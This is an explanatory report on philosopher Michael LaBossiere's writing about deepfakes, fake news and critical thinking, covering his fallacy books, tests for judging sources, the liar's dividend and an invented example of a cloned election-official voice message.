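# Michael LaBossiere on deepfakes, AI disinformation and critical thinking

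## LaBossiere's blog and fallacy books

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it seems to show something that did not happen. Deepfakes raise an old question about knowledge in a new form: when is it reasonable to believe what a recording seems to show? Michael LaBossiere, a philosophy professor at Florida A&M University, writes in a short essay on his site, A Philosopher's Blog, that "the old tools of critical thinking will still serve against deepfakes", so long as people know the technology exists. He gives only a quick example there, because a full account of the tools would go far beyond the essay's scope, but he has described them at length in books on fallacies and in essays on fake news, experts and conspiracy theories. Whether these tools also work against AI-made fakes, and how well, is an open question.

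According to the author note in LaBossiere's *110 Fallacies* (2023), he comes from Maine, earned his doctorate at Ohio State University, where he wrote for role-playing game publishers to pay for food, and then went to Florida A&M. His first philosophy book, *What Don't You Know?*, came out in 2008. In an essay on fake news on A Philosopher's Blog, he writes that he has taught students to be critical of claims, especially the news, for over two decades. The essay's method comes from his classes and partly from Moore and Parker's textbook *Critical Thinking*, which he would recommend to everyone if it were not so "absurdly expensive".

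LaBossiere wrote this classroom material for people who have a few minutes to assess a news story, not as research in the theory of knowledge. It is easy to apply to a suspicious video, but it covers some hard questions more briefly than a specialist would want.

LaBossiere publishes mainly on the blog and gathers its posts into collections, roughly one a year since the 2012–2013 volume. LaBossiere advertises the 2025 collection on the site. According to its blurb, it contains hundreds of entries, on subjects including exoskeletons, deepfakes and the fate of higher education.

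### The fallacy books

A fallacy is an error in reasoning in which the reasons given do not support the conclusion. LaBossiere (2010) first published *42 Fallacies*, a catalogue of these errors, on 4 November 2010. It describes each fallacy and gives some examples. The Kindle edition is 59 pages long, and the Fallacy Files, the logic website that publishes *Sources & Resources*, links to a free version.

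LaBossiere's *42 Fallacies* includes only informal fallacies and covers most of what a first course in critical thinking would. Several involve attacking a person instead of the person's argument (ad hominem, poisoning the well, guilt by association). Others are bad inferences about causes, such as post hoc, the assumption that whatever came first was the cause. The book also covers mistakes about samples and probability, like hasty generalization and the gambler's fallacy, and ways of avoiding the point, like the red herring and the straw man.

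In the larger *76 Fallacies*, LaBossiere adds entries such as moving the goal posts and incomplete evidence, along with three formal fallacies, which are errors in the logical form of an argument. *110 Fallacies* rewrites and expands that book. Its entry on "wicked motive", the mistake of rejecting a claim because the person making it has a nasty reason for doing so, shows the full format. LaBossiere sets out the bad reasoning as numbered premises and a conclusion, then gives an obvious example. Sally tells Sam, a hypochondriac with a tick on his skin, that deer ticks carry Lyme disease. She says it purely to torment him, but it is true. The entry then has a paragraph headed "Defense", on how to avoid being taken in, and a handful of political and domestic examples, two of them identical except that Democrats and Republicans swap places.

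*42 Fallacies* predates deepfakes by years. A philosopher interviewed in New Philosopher recalls early 2018 as a time "before most people had heard of deepfakes". *110 Fallacies* has no entry on deepfakes either, though they were familiar by 2023. Readers who want to use these books against AI fakes have to work out how to apply them.

### Two questions about an argument

In philosophy, an argument is a set of claims in which some, the premises, serve as reasons for accepting another, the conclusion. A claim with no reasons given for it is not yet an argument. LaBossiere suggests finding the conclusion by asking what the point is, and finding the premises by asking what evidence or reasons are given for it.

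He then asks whether an argument's premises logically support its conclusion, and whether those premises are true or at least plausible. He explains why these questions are separate by comparing reasoning to cooking. A cook can ruin excellent ingredients or do everything right with bad ones, and a person can likewise reason badly from true premises or flawlessly from false ones.

What counts as support depends on the kind of argument. In a deductive argument, the premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, and the argument is valid if the conclusion can't be false when the premises are true. "If P then Q; P; therefore Q" is valid whatever P and Q stand for, but "If P then Q; Q; therefore P" is invalid. LaBossiere gives an example of the invalid form: if Ted gets a 60 on the final, he will pass the class; he passed; so he got a 60. The conclusion doesn't follow because Ted might have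 got a 95. This invalid form is a formal fallacy, and a truth table will always show that it is invalid.

Most everyday arguments are inductive. Their premises make the conclusion more or less likely without guaranteeing it, and the arguments are called "strong" or "weak" accordingly. For LaBossiere, an informal fallacy is an inductive argument weak enough to count as a failure. Some informal fallacies fail because of their pattern. If someone argues that Android must be a bad operating system because many creepy geeks use it, the argument fails because it judges the product by its users, and any argument with that pattern has the same flaw. Others have a good pattern but fail on the details. A hasty generalization has the same form as a good opinion poll (X% of the Ys in the sample are Z, so about X% of all Ys are Z), but its sample is too small. A truth table can't reveal this flaw, so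 recognizing it requires some knowledge of sampling.

LaBossiere also warns that a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. Inferring that a conclusion is false because the argument for it is fallacious is itself a fallacy, which he calls the Fallacy Fallacy.

The deepfake essay doesn't mention fallacies or the two questions, so the following example is this report's application of LaBossiere's scheme. Suppose a video seems to show a mayor taking a bribe, and a viewer reasons that the mayor took a bribe, that mayors who take bribes should resign, and that this one should therefore resign. If the video is a deepfake, the first premise is false, but checking the argument for fallacies won't reveal this because the conclusion still follows from the premises.

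A deepfake mostly causes trouble at the second question, the one about premises. On that question, *110 Fallacies* offers only a few lines of advice, which are to check a premise against your own observations, your background beliefs and credible sources. The fake news essays go into much more detail. The fallacies are relevant one step earlier, when we ask how a viewer got from "there is a video of it" to "it happened", or why another viewer was so quick to dismiss the same video as a fake.

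### Deepfakes, synthetic media and fake news

Scholars define "deepfake" differently. Dhillon's 2019 definition, which appears in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, covers "any mimicry, manipulation, or synthesis of video or audio" that machine learning makes possible. It includes both the joke clips of Tom Cruise on TikTok and a forged confession, but excludes anything an editor does by hand. The law review article *Deepest Fakes* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires the result to be highly realistic. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, defines deepfakes as AI-generated media and treats realism as a matter of skill, with competent deepfakes being nearly indistinguishable from genuine recordings. For judging evidence, it makes sense to include still images and to leave realism and intent out of the definition, because it should also cover clumsy fakes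 and parodies that somebody later reposts without saying they are jokes.

Synthetic media is any text, image, audio or video that AI has produced, whether or not anyone means to deceive. The category is broader than deepfakes and includes, for example, essays written by chatbots, which are not deepfakes.

Misinformation is any false information, and disinformation is false information spread to deceive. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainians to surrender (*How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes*, Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025). The video was disinformation when people shared it to deceive, but only misinformation when a frightened viewer passed it on in good faith.

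LaBossiere usually uses the term "fake news", which doesn't match either exactly. Instead of a strict definition, LaBossiere gives a rough account based on the intention behind a story, its factuality and the method that produced it. Method matters most. A reporter who checks sources has produced real news even if the story turns out to be wrong. Making up a story that happens to be true doesn't count as producing real news, just as guessing the answer to a sum doesn't count as doing maths. Satire like *The Onion* is technically fake but benign.

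LaBossiere's stress on method is useful for thinking about AI, though he doesn't pursue this use in the deepfake essay. For example, a website might present an AI-generated clip of a real meeting as footage. If the clip is accurate in every detail, it is hard to call its content false. But no camera recorded it, so a viewer who takes it as a recording has a bad reason for a true belief. On LaBossiere's account, the website has still faked something.

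Testimony is what someone else tells us, when we take their saying it as a reason to believe it. Nearly everything in the news reaches us this way. Testimony is closely tied to the argument from authority, in which a person accepts a claim because a source says so. LaBossiere thinks this is reasonable when the source is qualified and fallacious when it is not, though textbook lists of fallacies can suggest that it is always an error. In *The Logic of Conspiracy Theories I* (2025), on A Philosopher's Blog, he points out that most of us believe in relativity because of Einstein, not because we have done the research. LaBossiere adds that it would be a mistake to believe him about quantum theory.

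### The posts and their dates

LaBossiere revises and reposts old essays, which makes the blog hard to date. The clearest case is the fake news essays, which began around the 2016 US presidential election. They cover what fake news is, why people believed "Pizzagate" (the story that Hillary Clinton ran a child sex ring from a Washington pizzeria), whether Facebook is responsible for what it delivers, and how to check a claim. Yet the essay on checking claims has an example about Joe Biden planning an armed rebellion against Donald Trump, and another about migrants eating cats and dogs. In the Facebook essay, LaBossiere calls Trump president elect and refers to his second term in the same sentence. AI comes into that essay as an afterthought. After saying that fake news is a real problem on Facebook, he adds, "As is AI slop," meaning the cheap AI-generated material that fills social media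 feeds.

The deepfake essay is undated. Its post number, 951, is higher than the 886 of the conspiracy theory essay, which is dated 27 March 2025 on A Philosopher's Blog, so the current version probably went up after that. It also appears on the blog beside a piece about an AI bubble that mentions investment rising from billions to trillions, which is consistent with a later date. At least one sentence seems older. LaBossiere writes that there seems to have been little use of deepfakes in American politics, but the 2024 campaign had already produced the robocalls and the fake pictures of Biden in military fatigues and of Trump among Black voters that *Deepest Fakes* lists. He may still consider that little use.

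In October 2024 LaBossiere published a post about AI in political advertising on A Philosopher's Blog. It mentions a 2023 ad by Florida governor Ron DeSantis's campaign that falsely showed Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public health official, but is mainly about disclaimers. Michigan and Florida require them on certain AI-made ads, and LaBossiere points out that Florida's law permits an ad that uses AI to deceive, provided it has a label. He also reports an experiment by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, in which people rated fictional candidates after watching their ads, some of which had an AI disclaimer. The disclaimers lowered trust by a small but statistically significant amount, even when the use of AI was harmless, and labelled attack ads made the attacker look worse than the target. LaBossiere doubts that this would hold for real candidates, since voters tend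 to forgive lies that suit them. He adds that a campaign's allies could secretly make a labelled attack ad against their own candidate so that it would backfire on the opponent.

Other posts cover parts of LaBossiere's critical thinking toolkit but are not about AI fakes. Besides the essay on authority, the March 2025 archive of A Philosopher's Blog (2025) has one on judging explanations, which he says should fit established facts and not be vague, ambiguous or circular. His checklist for deciding who counts as an expert appears in an essay about clinical trials. Around November 2024, the blog also reprinted the entry from *110 Fallacies* on the "Fire Hose of Falsehoods", the tactic of putting out more lies than anyone can refute, possibly using bots.

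The posts on chatbots are mostly about universities and jobs. LaBossiere signed up to argue in a debate on 8 April 2026 that AI will not destroy higher education, and set out his opening case on A Philosopher's Blog. An October 2024 post about students who cheat with ChatGPT is the most relevant to fakes, because it discusses software meant to tell AI work from human work. It cites a study in which such detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. At least one of the seven detectors flagged 89 of the 91 essays. LaBossiere concludes that teachers should be very careful about accusing anyone based on a program whose workings they can't inspect. Those detectors read text, so the figures don't directly measure errors in detecting fake video, but a false alarm does the same kind of harm in both cases, because someone's genuine work or recording gets dismissed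 as a machine's.

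## What deepfakes do to recordings as evidence

LaBossiere opens his essay on deepfakes with *Looker*, a 1981 film in which a corporation makes digital copies of supermodels and then murders them, presumably to avoid paying royalties. It was the first commercial film to attempt a realistic computer-generated character, and LaBossiere thinks it was also the first to predict that someone would replace people with digital versions for bad ends. Making a deepfake doesn't take Hollywood's resources, because the software has been easy to get for years.

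People first used deepfakes to put celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn actors, which LaBossiere calls "probably the least harmful aspect of deepfakes". He worries more about fake news videos and fakes that humiliate ordinary people or get them fired. That ranking is hard to defend, because a pornographic deepfake can hurt the person it depicts even if no viewer thinks it is real. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2020) reports that 96% of the roughly 15,000 deepfakes the security firm Deeptrace counted online in 2019 were pornography.

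Deepfakes also help people deny genuine recordings of themselves. LaBossiere imagines cheaters using "the deepfake defense", claiming that a real video of them is fake, and he notes that the defense works better as deepfakes improve. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". A false accusation of fakery can do damage even when it comes from someone other than the person in the recording. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video months after a stroke, and some of his opponents said that the military had faked it to hide his death. The video was probably real, according to Rini, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

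LaBossiere therefore splits the problem into recognizing fake recordings as fake and recognizing real ones as real. A method can do well at one and terribly at the other. For example, someone who rejects every video will never fall for a deepfake, but will also never learn anything from a video.

He compares this to the old skeptical problem of how we know that the external world is real, but says the deepfake problem is smaller and the goal is practical: we need only reasonable confidence, not certainty. No recording can rule out every possible forgery, so demanding certainty would let anyone use the deepfake defense successfully. How much confidence is enough depends on the situation, and LaBossiere leaves that to law and critical thinking, which have long dealt with levels of proof. For example, a criminal court requires stronger proof than a civil court, and it makes sense to want more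 evidence before reporting a neighbor to the police than before laughing at a clip.

LaBossiere works through only one example, a video of Taylor Swift killing cats. He says it would be reasonable to conclude that the video is a deepfake, because Swift does not seem like someone who would kill cats. He adds that deepfakes do not create physical evidence, such as the dead cats that a real killing would leave.

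Both points work well for cats, but many political fakes show someone talking, which would leave no bodies as evidence. The plausibility test is also weaker when the fake is less absurd. *Deepest Fakes* recounts that during the 2024 campaign, digital images showed Swift dressed as Uncle Sam and endorsing Donald Trump. She later endorsed Kamala Harris. Musicians often endorse candidates, so a viewer who knew little about Swift's politics had no strong reason to find the images implausible.

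### Spotting fakes by eye

LaBossiere's verdict on the Swift video doesn't depend on how the video looks, which helps because people are bad at spotting fakes by eye. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analyzed about 287,000 judgements that more than 12,500 people made in an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time, doing best on portraits of people and struggling with landscapes.

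Video seems to be no easier. When Runway, a company that sells video generators, asked people to sort real clips from generated ones, they were right 57.1% of the time. They scored 58–65% on clips of faces, hands and human actions, but only 45–47% on animals and architecture, which is worse than guessing. Runway has a commercial interest in its videos passing for real, but both people and detection software performed close to chance on a harder test that researchers built. The test had 271 real and 2,420 synthetic clips of one person speaking in public, which is the format a political faker would want. The synthetic clips came from seven recent generators.

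The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us* cites work by Köbis and colleagues in which participants did no better than chance at telling deepfake videos from real ones, but overestimated their ability to do so. Advice to look for odd blinking or a blurred jaw may therefore do harm if it leaves viewers confident in a check that no longer works.

### Hume's principle and the crisis actors

If viewers can't tell much by looking closely at a recording, they have to rely on what else they know. LaBossiere describes a principle for this in an essay about a conspiracy theory that followed the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Some surviving students spoke out against gun violence, and conspiracy theorists claimed that they were "crisis actors", people pretending to be victims on behalf of a secret power.

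LaBossiere's answer comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that our certainty about any matter of fact should be proportional to the strength of the evidence. Hume was writing about miracles, such as people walking on water or rising from the dead. *David Hume on Miracles and Social Media* points out that the only evidence for those was testimony. So the question was whether it was more likely that the miracle happened or that the witnesses were wrong.

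The evidence for crisis actors is usually pictures that seem to show the same person at several disasters. LaBossiere grants that this would be a good reason for suspicion if it really were the same person. But the pictures tend to be of low quality, with faces distorted by emotion, and people of similar age and hairstyle often look alike. Conspiracy theorists also had news footage of David Hogg, a Parkland student, in California. The footage did show Hogg, but he was a real Parkland student who had been in California.

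But if Hogg were an actor, he would have needed a fake identity in Parkland, and the other students, the teachers and the people who said they knew him would all have had to lie, since anyone could have exposed him by asking around. LaBossiere makes the same argument about the claim that nobody died at the Sandy Hook school shooting. Faking that would have required fake parents, police, records and funerals, and hundreds of people keeping the secret for years.

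LaBossiere does not apply this to deepfakes, but it extends easily to false claims that a real image is a deepfake. In 2024 Trump falsely claimed that photos of the huge crowds at Harris's rallies were fake. Calling the photos fake implies that the people who were there, the reporters, and everyone else who took a picture were lying or mistaken.

Counting how many people would have to be lying is much less helpful when few people were present. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released an audio recording from her phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard it "through my own body". The public did not believe him and he soon resigned. Rini tells this story to show what recordings could still do at the time. With today's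 voice cloning, Fukuda could more plausibly say the recording was fake, and only the reporter would have to be lying for that to be true.

### Putting numbers on it

LaBossiere gives no figures for any of this. The following example uses invented figures to illustrate how proportioning belief to evidence works when fakes become easy to make.

Suppose that an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having happened, judging by everything known before the video appears. If it did happen, there would be a video of it half the time. If it didn't, a fake video of it would turn up one time in a million. The rule for updating (Bayes' theorem) is to multiply the odds before seeing the video by this ratio:

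chance of a video if the event happened ÷ chance of a video if it did not

Here the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.000001, or 500,000. Multiplying the starting odds of about 1 to 10,000 by this ratio gives odds of about 50 to 1 that the event happened. When fakes are this rare, a video is enough to establish that a very unlikely event happened.

Now suppose fakes become easy to make, so that one turns up 1 time in 1,000 when the event did not happen. The ratio falls to 500, and the odds that the event happened are about 1 to 20. The viewer should now think the video is probably fake, as in the Taylor Swift case, even if it looks exactly the same as before. But the video still raises the probability of the event from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 21, so "it could be a deepfake" is no reason to treat it as worthless. A denial doesn't change much either, since a guilty person would usually deny it too.

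Deepfakes are more likely to deceive people when the claim was already plausible. Suppose the event had a 1 in 5 chance, say because the politician in the video already has a reputation for taking money. With the same easily made fakes, the odds are 500 times 1 to 4, or 125 to 1 in favor. A viewer who reasons perfectly will believe the video even if it is fake.

The odds may be even worse, because fakers choose what to fake. Someone who wants to ruin this politician will make the bribery video rather than the one with the cats. If such a fake would turn up 1 time in 10, the ratio is only 5 and the odds drop to 1.25 to 1, barely better than even. Viewers usually have no idea which of these rates is right, and they can't work it out from Hume's principle, which only covers how to use the rate.

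### Are recordings becoming a kind of testimony?

Several philosophers disagree about how the value of recordings as evidence changes when fakes become common. Their disagreement bears on whether the old tools are enough, though they are not replying to LaBossiere.

The fall in the ratio from 500,000 to 500 is roughly the loss that worries Don Fallis. In *Seeing is not believing*, he writes that we can't always be in the right place to see things for ourselves, and that video is often "the next best thing". He borrows a theory of signals from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a video carries more information the more it raises the probability of what it shows. As fakes spread, every video carries less information, including the genuine ones. Viewers may form false beliefs or suspend judgement about things they could have known.

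Rini is more concerned about what recordings do for testimony. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor said that we usually decide whether to believe something partly by how much we trust the person telling us, but that some evidence is strong enough to override that. Rini thinks recordings have had this role, which she calls an "epistemic backstop". They correct particular lies, as when the White House tapes exposed Richard Nixon in 1974. More important, in her view, they discourage people from lying in the first place, because anyone who talks about a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it.

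She fears a series of public fights over whether particular recordings are real. After enough of these fights, largely regardless of who wins them, people would trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever made it, as they do with a painting. A recording could then no longer settle a dispute between two people's accounts, because people would treat it as just another account.

Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, replies that video was never fully reliable, since people could always slow it down, hire a lookalike or lie about where they had filmed it. How strongly a video supports a claim has therefore always depended on its source and on what the audience already believes. Footage from a reputable news organization is still powerful evidence, while a realistic clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence. Harris recommends relying on trustworthy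 sources, but admits that people can misplace their trust or withhold it, as those who think the Moon landing was staged do.

Harris's view is the closest to LaBossiere's, whose tests also include background information and the source. It seems right about the evening news, but it doesn't restore everything Rini fears losing. The reporter's recording of Fukuda was valuable because the public did not have to take her word for it. A bystander with a phone and no reputation is in the same position, and on Harris's account their video is now limited evidence unless somebody with a reputation vouches for it. A second video from another angle may not help, because, as Harris notes, AI could produce any number of fakes that agree with each other.

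Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, criticizes both Fallis and Rini. Against Fallis, he argues that the number of deepfakes in existence is the wrong thing to count. Deepfakes of Franklin Roosevelt in an accurate educational film mislead nobody about what Roosevelt did, and fakes of a minor Moldovan actor do no harm to a viewer in London who has never heard of the actor. This correction is fair, since the rate that matters in the numerical example is how often a deceptive fake of this kind of event would reach this viewer. But that rate isn't necessarily low for famous politicians, and Sorell accepts that misinformation about celebrities is more likely to do damage.

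Sorell argues against Rini that the possibility of being recorded keeps only some people honest, such as public figures and people in a dispute. Most of us don't think about it when we leave a voicemail. He also doubts that deepfakes could make American politics much worse. Nixon's tapes mattered because most of the country followed the same few news sources, which it no longer does. Millions of people watched the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 live on television, but many Trump supporters still denied it or explained it away.

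That last example supports Sorell less than he thinks. Recordings did not persuade committed partisans, but he notes that they served as formal corroboration in the criminal cases that followed, where someone had to reach a verdict. If deepfakes made recordings less useful as evidence in such cases, that would be a real loss.

Sorell also cites an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), who showed each of 2,005 people one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Trump. Only 14.9% of those who saw a 4-second clip and 16.4% of those who saw a 26-second clip believed that Obama had said it, no more than the 16.9% who believed it after seeing a version that revealed the trick. Sorell takes this to show that high quality isn't enough to make a fake believable. But 36.9% of the people who saw the 26-second clip said they didn't know whether Obama had said it, compared with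 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. The deceptive clip's main effect was to make more people unsure, as Rini predicted.

In Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote describes how American newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s altered photographs so routinely that one magazine editor wrote "everybody fakes". According to the historian Andie Tucher, photographers argued about which alterations were acceptable, and photojournalism grew out of the norms they settled on. If Rini were right, readers should instead have stopped trusting photographs as a medium. Habgood-Coote concludes that we have always relied on the people around the camera as well as the camera, and that deepfakes are a sign that some of those people are breaking the rules.

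The history is a good reason to doubt predictions of collapse, but the same remedy may not be available now. A newspaper photographer had a job and a reputation to lose, but someone posting anonymously risks neither. Habgood-Coote's other evidence is also dated. In January 2023 he wrote that deepfakes of presidents Zelensky and Putin were too "janky" to be serious misinformation, but today's generators are far better.

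### What LaBossiere expects of others

LaBossiere is pessimistic about stopping deepfakes at the source, though he doesn't put the whole burden on viewers. He considers the technology morally neutral and objects only to its misuse, which makes it hard to justify controls on the technology itself. When the people depicted consent, he sees it as just a better version of the computer graphics that films and games already use. He compares it to guns, whose legitimate uses in hunting or self-defense don't excuse homicides.

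LaBossiere thinks controls on deepfakes would fail, like attempts to keep people from getting pirated films. Habgood-Coote is more hopeful and suggests undermining the practical knowledge needed to make realistic deepfakes. The evidence so far favors LaBossiere's view. Reddit banned its deepfake forum after press attention in 2018, but deepfake pornography continued elsewhere.

LaBossiere expects an arms race between deepfake and detection software, with governments funding both sides. One reason to think he is right is that forgers can use machine learning to modify a fake until it passes a forensic test, as the forensics expert Hany Farid explains in a passage Rini quotes. *Deepest Fakes* assumes that the forgers will win and that some fakes will be indistinguishable from real recordings in every respect. It argues that courts could still cope as they do with lying witnesses, by letting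 each side challenge the evidence and giving jurors the context. LaBossiere's advice is similar, but jurors have weeks to consider the evidence and lawyers on both sides to test it, which most viewers don't.

Platforms are the only group LaBossiere holds responsible, in an essay about fake news on Facebook. One could compare Facebook to a delivery company, which has to deliver a package intact but isn't responsible for its contents. LaBossiere imagines a business that ships "Artisanal Macedonian Pudding", which is really sugar and feces. The delivery company has done nothing wrong until it learns what is in the box. After that, it is knowingly taking part in a harmful deception, unless the customers also know what they are getting. If Facebook is more like a restaurant that sells the pudding, it is clearly in the wrong once it knows. Knowledge also matters when he compares Facebook to an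 advertising company and a news company.

Applied to deepfakes, this gives platforms a duty to stop presenting a video as real once they know it is fake. But if detection is falling behind, a platform often won't know, and one that profits from the clicks has a reason not to find out. To cover these cases, LaBossiere would have to add a duty to check whether videos are fake, which he doesn't defend there.

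### Deepfakes in American elections

LaBossiere suggests that American politics may have seen so little use of deepfakes because people judged them unnecessary or too risky. The 2024 campaign doesn't fit this account well. Besides the Swift images and the fakes of Biden and Trump already mentioned, a fabricated photo showed a younger Trump groping a minor beside the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Deepfakes did carry risk, since the consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls faced criminal charges and a large fine. LaBossiere's remark holds up better as a claim that deepfakes had little effect. Fact-checkers debunked the images, and Sorell had given reasons to expect that such fakes would rarely swing votes. A faker has to know which voters are undecided and what they care about, then reach them at the right moment. Cheap software doesn't help with any of that.

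The 2024 cases can't show how much campaigns used deepfakes in the November 2026 midterms, because the generators had improved a great deal by then. A fair count for 2026 would also have to include genuine recordings that candidates dismissed as fakes, which a list of debunked videos leaves out.

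## How to check a claim and its source

LaBossiere teaches a three-step procedure for checking a news story, drawn partly from Moore and Parker's textbook. You compare the claim with your own observations, then with your background information (everything you already believe or know that bears on its plausibility), and then assess its source. He calls this "surprisingly quick and easy" and argues that anyone with time to read fake news has time to think about it, though many claims aren't worth the effort.

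After checking a claim and its source, you accept the claim, reject it or suspend judgment. Acceptance and rejection come in degrees, so you also have to decide how confident to be. Suspending judgment is especially useful with deepfakes, because a viewer who thinks the only options are "real" and "fake" will often have to pick one without good evidence.

LaBossiere admits that your own observations rarely help you check the news, because you usually weren't there. They would help if a story reported a major riot near your home on a day when you saw nothing unusual. Background information applies to far more stories, but it is only as reliable as the beliefs you start with. Everyone has some false beliefs and doesn't know which ones. Wishes and fears also distort people's sense of what is plausible. Your judgment of a story therefore depends heavily on its source.

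### Judging a source

Relying on a source means using an argument from authority, which LaBossiere sets out roughly like this:

1. A is an authority on subject S.
2. A makes claim C about S.
3. Therefore, C is true.

He considers this a fairly weak argument even when the authority is a good one, because the listener has no direct evidence for C and relies on A to be both accurate and honest. Still, a real expert is more likely to be right than wrong about a considered claim in their own field. He gives these tests for deciding whether to rely on someone:

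- The person needs sufficient expertise, judging by their education, experience, accomplishments, reputation and position. How much is sufficient depends on the claim. Someone with a few college biology courses can tell you how a virus replicates, but isn't an expert in epidemiology.
- The claim has to be within that expertise. A world-famous physicist has no special authority on morality or politics.
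- The other experts in the field need to agree to an adequate degree. If they are badly split, anyone can find a qualified expert for either side. Picking the dissenter you happen to agree with is bad reasoning.
- The person must not be significantly biased. A doctor who owns a company that makes an antiviral drug is a weaker source on whether it works, but rejecting the doctor's claim for that reason alone would be an ad hominem fallacy.
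- The field has to be a legitimate one, which rules out experts on treating Ebola with magic quartz.
- You need to know who the authority is. Nobody can assess an unnamed expert, so it may be best to suspend judgment.

LaBossiere adds that the expert should be honest. He applies the same tests to institutions, which can become less credible. For example, a federal agency loses its authority when it replaces its experts with political loyalists.

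For news, LaBossiere recommends comparing the site's address with the news organization's official one, since fake sites imitate real ones. He also recommends checking whether several professional outlets have the story. He includes Fox News and CNN, whose reporting he considers generally accurate even though their opinion shows are slanted. If a seemingly major event is missing from all the professional outlets, there's a good chance it didn't happen. His other suggestion is to look the story up on fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes.

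A source with a name and a title can still be fake. One online defender of the Pizzagate story called himself Representative Steven Smith of the 15th District of Georgia, but Georgia has only 14 districts.

Real experts also pass on fakes. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes how Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated video in March 2026 of missiles falling on Tel Aviv, days after American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Araud presumably knows a lot about Israel, but diplomats have no special skill in verifying footage. Viewers can catch this with LaBossiere's test about the area of expertise, provided they notice that the claim needing an expert is that the footage is genuine.

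### Why method matters more than truth

LaBossiere trusts professional outlets because of their methods, though they sometimes get things wrong. For the same reason, his account of fake news puts method ahead of intention and factuality, which are less conclusive than one might expect.

Fake news, like lying, involves an intent to deceive. Some fake news operators use deceit to make money. The profit motive alone doesn't make their news fake, since legitimate newspapers have it too. Other operators deceive for a political cause and might say that the good outweighs the harm. LaBossiere replies that deceit presented as real news is fake news even if that defense succeeds.

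Real news is meant to present facts, which are claims shown to be true to the required degree. Honest people can still disagree about a factual question, such as whether a particular tariff would help the economy, and the side that turns out to be wrong hasn't produced fake news. LaBossiere doesn't count value judgments as news, so people can criticize the claim that shrinking the government is morally right, but it isn't fake news.

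LaBossiere distinguishes reporters from fakers by their method, which he explains by comparing news to physics. Physicists who study dark matter are doing science even if it turns out not to exist. If LaBossiere made up a story about matter in a parallel universe, he wouldn't be doing science, even if the story turned out to be right. By the same reasoning, a reporter who gets a story wrong can still be doing journalism, while someone who makes up a story isn't, even if it turns out to be true.

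This makes sense as practical advice. Readers often can't tell whether a story is true or what its author intended, but they can look for signs of method, such as identified sources and verifiable data. LaBossiere acknowledges that fakers can invent those too. His definition also implies, though he doesn't say so, that real news can be false. If a newsroom carefully checks a deepfake and is still fooled, its report counts as real news even though the event never happened.

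### A fake message about voting hours

The following example is invented, since LaBossiere doesn't work through a fake this ordinary. On the evening before an election, a voice message spreads through a neighborhood group chat. The speaker sounds like the county's elections supervisor and says the polls will close at 5 p.m. tomorrow instead of 7 because of a power failure. Someone has cloned the supervisor's voice from a recording of a public meeting.

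The voter has no relevant observation, because the claim is about tomorrow. The voter has only heard a phone play a sound like the supervisor's voice, which cloning software can produce, though recognizing the voice may feel like a relevant observation.

Background information helps some voters. Those who know that state law normally sets polling hours will wonder how a county official could change them by voice message. Those who remember the fake Biden robocalls of 2024 will also know that people make this kind of fake just before elections. But power failures and last-minute changes to polling places do happen, and nothing in the message is as absurd as Taylor Swift killing cats, so most people will find it plausible.

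The tests of expertise make things worse because the supervisor does so well on them. The supervisor has the right position and experience and is speaking about their own job, and the message gives a name. But nearly all the tests examine the first premise of the argument from authority, that A is an authority. A voice clone makes the second premise false, because the supervisor never made the claim. LaBossiere does warn that people may falsely attribute claims to a credible expert, but only in a brief aside, and for deepfakes this is the main problem. The voter should ask who sent the message, though in a group chat full of forwarded messages nobody may know.

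The practical checks work better, but some take too long. Local news may not have reported anything by 9 p.m., whether the message is real or fake. LaBossiere's rule about missing stories is meant for major events, which every newsroom would cover quickly, not for a change of hours in one county. Fact-checkers will probably be slower still. The best check is to look at the county's official website, or call the elections office on a number from that site rather than from the message. This also protects the voter from dismissing a genuine announcement as a deepfake.

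If nobody answers the phone and the website has nothing new, the voter should suspend judgment, but still has to decide when to vote. Going before 5 p.m. works whether the message is true or false. If the message had said the polls would stay open until 9, the voter should still plan to vote by 7. People can often act sensibly without knowing whether a recording is real, as long as one option is safe either way. Forwarding the message isn't safe if the message is false, so that should wait for confirmation.

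### Lateral reading

Checking the county's website is an example of what media literacy teachers call lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it instead of studying the page for signs of reliability. LaBossiere doesn't use the term in his procedure, but comparing several outlets and consulting fact-checkers are lateral reading. Looking for identified sources within a story or judging an expert by the biography on the expert's own site is not lateral reading. A competent fake will pass those checks because the faker controls everything on the page.

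LaBossiere also puts the source last, after the reader has considered how plausible the claim is, while a lateral reader starts looking elsewhere almost at once. His order saves time with absurd claims, because the reader can reject them without looking anything up. With the voting message, the first two steps take time and may leave the voter half convinced before they reach the useful step, checking the source.

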